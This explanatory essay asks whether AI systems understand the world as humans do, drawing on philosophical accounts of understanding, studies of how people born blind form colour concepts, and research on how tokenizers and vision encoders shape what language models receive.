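# Whether advanced AI systems understand the world in ways resembling human understanding

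## What would it mean for a machine to understand the world as people do?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science study whether an AI system that can talk about strawberries or grief understands anything about them, and whether its understanding resembles a person's. People learn about the world through their bodies, for example by seeing a strawberry, picking it up and tasting it. Today's AI systems learn from recorded data, much of it text and images that people made, yet they can discuss strawberries as if they knew the same fruit.

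Until large language models arrived, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how that agreement broke down. A 2022 survey asked natural-language processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

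*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) shows why the question matters in practice with the example of a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing case and gets back an intriguing diagnosis. How far the doctor should trust the diagnosis depends on whether the model has learned how the causes and symptoms of the disease are connected or has only reproduced the way doctors write. The model's average score on medical tests is of limited help because the case is unusual.

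### The systems in question

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the network's errors.

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they are often words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The model then represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Later layers revise the list based on the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" may stop representing features of the animal if "baseball" came earlier.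 A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or video, commonly by turning them into tokens too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model gains a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it with smaller specialised datasets, human feedback, and rewards for correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

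*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines by computer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the newest version of Claude also designed three working electronic devices from scratch and helped engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible.

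### Understanding as a relation

Whether a system that does such things understands anything depends partly on what "understand" means. To make the question precise, Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), start from an idea common among philosophers, that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. They treat understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. "Does AI understand?" is then incomplete, much as "Is Maria taller?" is, until someone specifies the system and the target.

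The system in question might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with access to a search engine, or the model and its human user together. The answer can differ depending on which is meant. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, an early system that connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The question should also specify what the system is supposed to understand. A model might understand English syntax but have little understanding of the person who is typing, and understanding a person may be a different sort of thing from understanding syntax.

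### Two predictors of falling objects

Chen and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One, LOOK-UP, holds a table of how far an object was observed to fall in one second, two seconds, and so on. It returns the entry that matches the input and gets 83% of the answers right on one test.

EQUATION has no table. It computes

d = ½ × g × t²

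where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. That makes 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two. The formula ignores air friction, which slows real objects down, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP wherever the table has a real measurement to offer. On the same test it scores 76%.

Two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, accept all these facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it does better on the test. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it captures something about the process that produces the distances, which LOOK-UP's table contains at best implicitly. Running the test again would not settle the matter, because they disagree about what understanding consists of. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what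 understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks it is only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

In Dr Benchmark's ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Precedents include the Turing test, in which an observer tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages, and Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. The account also fits the habits of AI developers, who compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

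An ability-based account does not have to rank LOOK-UP above EQUATION, though. Suppose someone asks both systems about a fall of 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table. EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, which is about right if friction is small, and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the ability that matters is predicting falls in general, EQUATION has more of it. LOOK-UP's lead then reflects the choice of test questions, and a test full of times between the table's entries would reverse the ranking.

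Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers noticed that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict the correct one. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's performance dropped to roughly the level of guessing.

Cases like BERT's give researchers a reason to examine what happens inside a system. Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding depends on what a system represents internally. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP has only a list of instances. Researchers who favour this approach often look for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that the system can use to predict it. Some have decoded such structures from trained networks.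 *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a related condition, which LOOK-UP fails, that the system must track a property of its target systematically, without memorizing it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) develops a model-based account in more detail, with three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has a single internal representation for a thing however it is presented, so that "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge activate the same feature. At the second level, the model connects such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest level, it has a compact principle that ties many facts together. In these terms, LOOK-UP stores facts about falling, and EQUATION has the principle.

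Model-based accounts are hard to apply because nobody has settled which internal properties count, and the techniques for detecting them can be unreliable. A system may also have a representation that it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues imagine research revealing that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, even though the person keeps misapplying it. It would be odd to say that this person understands the law. Hybrid accounts address this by requiring both the right structure and the right performance, which seems safest when both can be inspected.

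### Causal history and experience

Some philosophers would add further requirements to either account, including one about causal history. A system might sort pictures into numbered classes and put a certain picture in class 949. Its accuracy and internal features don't determine what class 949 represents. The class represents strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A stranger, Alex B., is so similar that the same conversations with her would have left the system in the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must be relying on its history, because nothing else about the system would differ if it had talked to Alex B. instead.

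The question of machine understanding involves grounding, the connection between a symbol or representation and what it is about, through perception, action or another causal link. Philosophers disagree about how direct the link has to be. Some accept a link through the people who wrote the training texts, at least some of whom had perceived the things they wrote about. Others require sensorimotor grounding, a connection through sensing and bodily movement.

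A requirement of this kind can favour LOOK-UP. If its entries are real measurements, they tie it very closely to the world, including the effects of air friction, but only for those objects falling in those conditions. Chen and colleagues do not say where EQUATION's formula came from, but remark that real measurements probably shaped it in some way.

The other possible requirement is subjective experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she has no idea yet what love is. The girl may know what the word means, but her mother thinks she hasn't felt it. Understanding another person's grief may likewise take some experience of what grief is like. It is much less clear what experience would add to an understanding of falling objects, and Chen and colleagues grant that this requirement does not readily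 distinguish EQUATION from LOOK-UP. There is also no widely accepted way to measure experience, so the requirement currently has no agreed test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most important criterion may depend on how people use the system: performance in a tool, internal structure in a system that people study to learn something (such as a chess program), and history and experience in a therapist or companion.

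### Understanding, human understanding and consciousness

People often run three questions together: whether a system understands at all, whether it understands in a human way, and whether it is conscious.

Some critics say that language models don't understand anything because they only match patterns. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor still has to distinguish pattern-matching that tracks the causes of a disease from pattern-matching that tracks surface features, and that anyone who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. This seems right, but it shows only that people need some such concept, not whether a given model meets it for a given disease.

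Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, report and the control of action. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents results that could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness in language models, but says they do not bear on phenomenal consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes both from sentience, which is pleasant or unpleasant experience, and notes that a capacity such as spatial orientation can in principle exist without consciousness or sentience. Consciousness also does not guarantee understanding. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and is conscious but understands no Chinese.

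Understanding cannot be completely separated from consciousness here, because philosophers disagree about whether some understanding requires consciousness. Chen and colleagues mention that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. Many people know this figure, but seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn gives them something more. Perhaps it is a deeper understanding, or perhaps a different kind that a being without experience could not have.

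A machine that understands the world as people do might still lack consciousness, unless that kind of understanding requires experience. A machine could also understand a great deal in a way quite unlike any person's.

Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, the internal representations that a person or a machine uses to classify, infer and think about a kind of thing. They describe human concepts as acting as simple causal models that need little data. Their example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short account based on gravity. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) traces this preference for simplicity to social life, because people have to demonstrate their understanding to others and pass it on. EQUATION suits that purpose well, since it fits on one line and a teacher can explain it in a lesson.

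A large network might predict nearly every fall correctly, even with friction and for times and objects absent from its training, using thousands of overlapping rules of thumb that nobody can summarise. On an ability-based account, it would understand falling objects better than EQUATION does. It would still not understand them as a physicist does. Mitchell and Krakauer allow for such cases when they ask whether some systems might have "a new, nonhuman form of understanding".

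A person who can explain how something works can usually also predict what it will do, and teachers and examiners rely on this. Queloz and Beckmann think that many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a language model's outputs, so a good explanation from a model is much weaker evidence that it can also predict correctly.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental features to something that is not human, while anthropocentric bias means denying that a system has an ability because it lacks the human form of that ability. Lin sees both errors in current debate. Some people take fluent answers as a sign of beliefs and feelings, while others take the lack of a body as proof that a model has no access to meaning. Lin holds that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks,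 but that they lack the embodied, experiential understanding humans have. How much they lack depends on how much of a human concept comes from the body, and cognitive scientists disagree about that too.

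## How do the senses shape human concepts?

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. He thought someone who had never seen might learn to call marigolds yellow and still suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture. But a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, though not its colour, because people can feel shape. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) discuss these arguments in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, which reports an experiment with people born blind.

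Locke's correspondent William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if they gained sight. Molyneux and Locke both thought not. If they were right, the seen cube and the felt cube are separate ideas, and people have to learn from experience that the two go together.

Colour is a better test than shape of how far concepts depend on the senses, because people can perceive colour only by sight. If concepts need sensory experience, people born blind should have the most trouble with colour.

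### Perceptual symbols and amodal symbols

According to embodied views of cognition, thinking reuses the brain's systems for perceiving and moving. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) summarises a leading version, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols. When a person handles a strawberry, they attend to some aspects of the experience, such as its colour or the feel of its seeds, and the brain stores traces of them, called perceptual symbols. Related symbols from many encounters join up in what Barsalou calls a simulator. When the person later thinks about strawberries, the simulator partly re-enacts the original perceptual and motor activity. Which parts it re-enacts depends on the context. Wondering whether strawberries are ripe might bring back more of their colour, while thinking about washing them might bring back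 more of their feel. This re-enactment, or simulation, can also combine old traces in new ways, which is how someone can think about a dragon without having seen one.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson claimed that abstract thought takes its structure from bodily experience. For example, English speakers say that prices rise and spirits sink, as if amounts and moods had a height.

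The opposing view holds that concepts are amodal, meaning they have no sensory format. The senses deliver information, the brain converts it into symbols somewhat like the words of a language, and thinking uses only those symbols. The symbol for red would then resemble the color no more than the word "red" does.

*Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main objections to embodied and amodal accounts of concepts. Embodied accounts have difficulty explaining concepts that have no physical referent, and the radical ones imply that blind and sighted people should represent the world very differently. Amodal accounts leave it unclear how symbols connect to the things they stand for, which is known as the grounding problem. One intermediate position is that concepts consist of amodal symbols that exchange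 information with the sensory systems, and that a concept without this connection is poorer but still a concept.

Ostarek and Bottini think the debate has stalled partly because researchers often report results that fit both views. They separate three possibilities. Simulation might be necessary for conceptual thought, it might be unnecessary but useful when a person can do it, or it might accompany thought without contributing to it.

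### Action words, injuries and visual noise

Brain-imaging studies have often found that words for actions activate brain areas used to perform those actions, and that words for visible objects activate visual areas. On one theory, hearing "kick" sets off some of the activity involved in moving a leg, and this activity is part of understanding the word. But the scans can't show whether understanding depends on this activity, which is also less regular than the theory suggests. Ostarek and Bottini cite a meta-analysis in which action concepts consistently produced responses in and around areas sensitive to visual motion, but not in motor areas.

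A common behavioural experiment has a similar weakness. People read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, then see a picture and decide whether the sentence mentioned the object in it. They answer faster when the picture shows the eagle with outstretched wings than with folded wings. They may have simulated a flying eagle, or they may just know that flying eagles spread their wings, and that knowledge could be stored in any format.

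Injury and illness give more direct evidence because they show what happens when part of the system fails. Parkinson's disease impairs movement, and many researchers have reported that patients also have trouble with action words. But many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways too. A later study used tightly controlled wording and a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, and it found no such deficit. People born without hands understand and remember hand actions about as well as anyone else, although one study found a weakness in their short-term memory for actions. They have watched other people use their hands, so they might simulate how hand actions look instead of how they feel to perform.

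The evidence is better for vision. In several experiments, people answered questions about words while viewing meaningless visual patterns. The patterns made them worse at judging whether a table is round, but not at judging whether it is furniture. In a separate task, 205 people decided whether words named living things while doing a visual task with nonsense shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things that people have more visual experience with. Nonsense shapes don't represent any concept that could interfere with the words, so the interference probably arises in visual processing itself.

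Results for movement are more mixed. Squeezing a ball made people slower to name tools whose handles pointed towards the squeezing hand, but tapping a hand or foot had no effect on how people processed the corresponding verbs. Visual noise did not reliably remove the eagle effect, which may therefore not come from visual simulation.

These experiments suggest that sighted people use some visual processing when they think about how things look, but the experiments can't show whether a person could do so without that processing.

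### Visual words without sight

Blind children start using words for colour and vision early. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Kim and colleagues recount that she also knew that milk is white and that her dog was golden.

Such words may still be harder to learn without sight. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared parents' reports on 36 children born blind and 72 sighted children with equally large vocabularies. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". The reports cover only the words the children said, and a child may understand a word well before saying it.

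By adulthood, much of the difference has disappeared. Blind and sighted adults largely agree on how similar in meaning verbs such as "sparkle", "glimmer" and "stare" are. Ostarek and Bottini point out that this doesn't refute embodied theories, because the judgments mostly reflect differences in intensity and steadiness, which sounds also have. A blind person could understand "flash" by analogy with a sudden noise.

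Colour is harder to translate into another sense. Locke told of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. But some people born blind judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, placing red near orange and far from green. When researchers plot these judgments, they get the colour wheel.

### What animals look like

Kim and colleagues studied how blind people learn what things look like. They tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and compared them with a second sighted group of 35 people online. Participants read animal names in Braille or print. They ranked animals by size and height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also picked the odd one out by shape from sets of three, and said whether various animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

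One obvious explanation is that blind people remember what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey. They should then do best with features that are easy to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured this ease by asking sighted participants to label their piles and calculating Simpson's diversity index:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the total number of words people gave and nᵢ is the number of times they gave a particular word. The index, D, is the chance that two words picked at random from the answers are the same. If seven people say "white" and three say "pale", D is 48/90, or about 0.53.

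| Feature | Ease of description (D) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, although it was the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind participants' sorting showed no such groups.

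Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers without ever hearing a robin described. This works for shape and texture but not for colour, because related animals often differ in colour and unrelated ones often share it.

The participants' disagreements fit this explanation well. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich was the odd one out in shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, whereas almost all the sighted participants said skin. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants (55%) correctly said that sharks have scales,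 but 75% of sighted participants said skin, as the scales are too fine to see easily.

Blind participants also made fewer fine distinctions. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

The result for colour has other possible explanations. Kim and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out one that goes back to Locke, that a sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word to a memory of white, while a blind person only learns that two words go together. Another is that people seldom mention the colours of animals, even though they are easy to describe. Anceresi and colleagues discuss work by Molly Lewis and others, who found that statistical patterns in written language predicted both blind and sighted people's judgments of animals. The patterns predicted colour judgments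 less well than shape judgments, and only for the blind group.

Ostarek and Bottini add that an animal's colour rarely matters to people, whereas a green banana is unripe and a black one may be rotten. Some researchers have found that blind people know the colours of fruit and vegetables fairly well. These explanations don't rule out that people infer an animal's properties from its kind, since they have to learn from somewhere that ostriches are birds before they can infer anything from it.

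### Facts about colour and reasons for colour

In 2021, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues published a study of what 20 blind and 19 sighted adults knew about the colours of things and how colours work. Participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Some objects were natural, such as lemons. Others were manufactured, with colours that either matter to their function, as with stop signs, or don't, as with cars.

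Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that blind participants agreed with one another much less than sighted participants did about the colours of things. For example, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half the blind participants did.

However, the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both judged that two lemons were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and both expected stop signs to match. As a control, participants also rated how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object. Both groups gave higher ratings to manufactured things than to natural ones, so they weren't simply treating natural things as more uniform in every respect.

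With real objects, blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast than sighted participants between natural things and things like cars. The researchers also described invented objects from an imaginary island, and for these the contrast did not differ detectably between the two groups. Nobody could have seen these objects or memorised facts about them, so the answers had to come from a more general understanding of where colours come from. The participants' explanations also suggest such an understanding. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), blind people sometimes gave different answers from sighted people about objects' colours. Someone who names the wrong colour for a polar bear can still give a coherent reason why it would be that colour.

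In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says the study is evidence against the common intuition, going back to Locke, that blind people learn only shallow facts from conversation. She thinks conversation conveys how colour works better than it conveys which objects have which colours. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, thinks language is almost certainly the source of this knowledge. The study seems to refute Locke if he meant that blind people could learn only labels, but its tasks don't test whether they can know what yellow looks like, which he may have meant instead.

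Hauptman and colleagues extended the work in 2025 by asking 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job, for example by attracting children or marking flavours.

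Both blind and sighted participants gave more colours to those objects. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. The estimates also closely followed other people's ratings of how useful it was for each object to have many colours. When explaining an answer about fairy tale books, one sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention.

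### Gesture and touch

Most of these tasks used words, but people may know things about an object that they find hard to put into words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the gestures of 30 sighted Turkish speakers and 30 who had been blind from birth or early life. Participants heard a word such as "spoon", "bridge" or "lion" and had six seconds to convey it with silent gestures so that another person could later guess it.

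Blind participants produced gestures for fewer animals and fewer large objects, such as bridges, than sighted participants did. The groups did not differ reliably for objects that people handle, such as spoons. To represent a spoon, sighted participants tended to mime eating with it, whereas blind participants often shaped their hands like its hollow bowl. Blind participants traced outlines in the air about a quarter as often as sighted participants.

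The same people then wrote down features of each thing. Blind participants listed animals' sounds more often than sighted participants did, and their colours and sizes less often. They also mentioned the shapes of large objects more often, even though they drew those shapes less. Mamus and colleagues suggest that knowing in words that something is round or long may differ from knowing its contours through perception. But blind participants also traced and mimed everyday objects less often, so some of the difference may come from never having watched other people gesture.

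In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers who became blind early in life and 17 sighted ones to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each of several senses. Blind participants rated touch higher, averaging 3.35 against 2.74 for sighted participants. The difference appeared for musical instruments, food, fabrics and even things known for their smell, but not for animals. Most of the animals were ones people seldom touch, such as alligators and storks.

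The groups' average ratings for vision did not differ reliably, at 4.09 for blind participants and 4.36 for sighted ones. However, the question was about what "people" experience, not what the participants themselves experience. Blind participants could answer it from what they know about sighted people, so the result doesn't show that their own concepts contain visual information. The two groups also agreed less about which things are more visual than others, with their ratings correlating at 0.55 for vision, compared with 0.93 for touch.

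### Two forms of the same knowledge

Brain imaging suggests how blind and sighted people could know the same fact about colour in partly different ways. Ostarek and Bottini describe an experiment in which people in a scanner judged the similarity of colour words. In sighted people, activity in a visual area involved in perceiving colour reflected how similar the colours were, while in blind people, activity in temporal areas related to language did. In another experiment, on the typical colours of fruit and vegetables, part of the temporal lobe represented colour similarity in both groups, but the visual area did so only in sighted people.

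The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi and others have proposed a dual-coding account, in which the brain stores knowledge of properties such as colour in two forms. In this account, a sighted person who knows that tomatoes are red has one representation derived from seeing them and another derived from language, while a person born blind has only the one derived from language. This would explain how blind people can reason about colour without seeing it, and why visual noise interferes with sighted people's thinking about how things look.

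Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early life make the same association, but less strongly. Language may be enough to pass on the association, and sight may strengthen it.

Anceresi and colleagues looked for signs that blind people rely more on language. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italians heard real and invented words and pressed a key to say which were real. Using embeddings based on which words occur near one another in a large body of text, they calculated how close each word was to its five nearest neighbours in meaning. Both groups recognised words with close neighbours faster, but the effect was stronger in the blind group. This difference was barely statistically significant, so it is suggestive at most.

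Brain scans also can't show that people use either form of knowledge. Studies of patients with brain damage could, but they are hard to interpret. Some patients can no longer see colours properly but still know what colours things are, which suggests that the two forms are stored separately. But a patient might pass a test of colour knowledge just because the words "grass" and "green" often occur together.

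One unusual patient can see colours and say what colour an object typically is, but has great difficulty naming colours or matching a colour name to a patch. Ostarek and Bottini take this as a sign that perception may not be enough for a full concept of colour. People may also need language to separate the colour from the object.

### What blindness can't show about machines

Together, the studies make it unlikely that people need to simulate seeing a colour to have a concept of it. Sensory experience still affects how detailed concepts are and how people organise them. Mamus and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind people knew that apples are red but, unlike sighted people, did not use colour to judge which fruits and vegetables were alike. People can learn much else about the visible world through language, including why things have the colours they do.

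Blind people can learn about colour through language, but this doesn't show that a language model could learn about the whole world from text, because a model trained only on text has no senses at all. Blind people can draw on their other senses when they learn a word for something they can't see. They can use a sudden noise to make sense of a flash, or explore a spoon with their fingers. Hauptman and colleagues, who tested a text-only version of the older language model GPT-4, similarly note that it had no touch, hearing or smell to draw on.

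Blind people also have bodies and social lives that give them reasons to care about what they can't see. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of someone blind from birth who wants a shirt that matches a pair of trousers. They can ask a friend for help, act on the advice and find out what other people think of the result.

Blind people and language models may also learn differently from language. A model trains on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime, and can retain much more of it. GPT-4 could report that axolotls are pink, while many blind adults are unsure of the colour of a polar bear but can explain why two stop signs are the same colour. A model might simply have stored a correct answer that a person has to work out. Hauptman and colleagues attribute a causal understanding of colour to people, but leave open whether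 language models learn anything like it.

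## Does a machine's access to data differ in kind from human perception?

Someone born blind can still pick up a lemon, smell it and cut it open. A language model trained only on text has no such access to lemons, and a multimodal model gets pictures of lemons that somebody else took. These systems may only have fewer or poorer senses than people do. Or receiving data may be different in kind from perceiving, so that no amount of extra data would turn one into the other.

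### A lemon by three routes

When a person looks at a lemon, light bounces off it and lands on the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) describes how the retina samples the middle of the view finely and the edges coarsely, with little information about colour at the edges. The image on the retina covers only the front of the lemon, grows as the person comes closer and changes with the lighting. A hand, by contrast, can close around most of the lemon at once, from no particular viewpoint, and the peel feels the same in the dark.

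A single glance therefore misses a lot, including the back of the lemon and most of the detail in whatever is beside it. People make up for this by moving. They look again, turn the lemon over, squeeze it or sniff it.

A language model's access to the world starts when someone writes, for example, "There's a lemon on the table." Most of the loss of detail happens in the writing, before the model receives anything. The sentence leaves out the shade of yellow, the dent in the peel and the distance to the table's edge. But a sentence can also include facts that you couldn't learn by looking, such as whose tree the lemon came from.

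A tokenizer then turns the sentence into numbered tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from frequently occurring chunks of text, so a common word such as "lemon" may get its own token. This step loses none of the text, because anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into the sentence. But the number for "lemon" doesn't show which letters are in the word, let alone what a lemon looks like, so the model has to learn both from its training.

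The third route starts with a photograph. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, studied LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model that takes in an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each patch has 196 pixels, and each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a patch amounts to 588 numbers. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into embeddings, and a further step converts these into the form that the language model uses for tokens.

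After that, the model's representation of the lemon's patches depends partly on what surrounds the lemon, such as the table it sits on. Vilas and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of an object's patches in a complete photograph and in the same photograph with the background replaced by plain grey. On a scale where 1 means no change, the average similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in a second model.

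A photograph keeps things that the sentence lost, such as the lemon's outline, its colour in that light and its place on the table. It has no weight, smell or far side. Some of the detail in the file then disappears inside the model, and how much depends on the design:

- The model Gemma 3, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages them in blocks of 16, which leaves 256 tokens.
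- *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 codes from a fixed list and adds these codes to the vocabulary it uses for text. The codes come from a network that learned only to reconstruct pixels, without any matching of pictures to words.

*ResVision* (2026) measures this loss in Qwen3.8's vision encoder, where one token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers tried to reconstruct coarse and fine striped patterns from the finished tokens. When the stripes repeated more often than about every 42 pixels, the reconstruction captured less than half of the variation in the original. In one photograph, the four white stripes on a shoe fell within two tokens at normal size, and the model counted three. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model counted four, although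 enlarging a picture adds no information. The pores in a lemon's peel could likewise be present in the file but practically absent from the tokens.

### Letters inside tokens

Until recently, language models could not count the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* explains that they failed because they never receive the word as a sequence of letters. A reader can see the letters on the page, whereas a model is more like someone who hears the word and has to remember how to spell it.

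The tokens don't make the task impossible, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens:

#ᵣ(strawberry) = #ᵣ(straw) + #ᵣ(berry) = 1 + 2 = 3

Here #ᵣ is the number of r's, and the tokenizer splits the word in two. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word.

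*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, most of them from 2024, on counting letters and finding their positions. The best, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but located its first occurrence only 65% of the time. Counting errors depended more on the length of the word and how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word, which mattered little. Position errors became more common as the token containing the letter got longer, as one would expect if long tokens hide the order of their letters.

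Some of the failure arises after tokenization, inside the model. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave a counting task to small open models that had to answer immediately, and most did little better than guessing among three options. Yet simple classifiers could read information about the letters from the models' early and middle layers. Components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer. These models failed to use information that had survived tokenization.

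By November 2025, leading models could correctly count the r's in "strawberry". But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that slight changes, such as misspelling the word with an extra r, could still cause errors, and presents evidence that developers had trained some models on the question. Uzan and Pinter note that a model can also spell the word out first or run a program that counts the letters. Tokens therefore limit what a model receives directly, but it can often work out the rest, as people do with the side of a lemon they can't see.

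### Sensing the end of a line

Tokens can also support a sensitivity that people lack. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, handles text with lines of a fixed maximum width, as in many old emails. Each line breaks just before a word that would not fit. A person writing on paper can see the edge coming, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, without an edge or word lengths. By the third line, it still predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

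Gurnee and colleagues traced how it does so:

1. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, which gives its position in the current line.
2. It estimates the width of the text from the earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to get the number of characters left.
4. It compares that number with the length of the word it is about to predict. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

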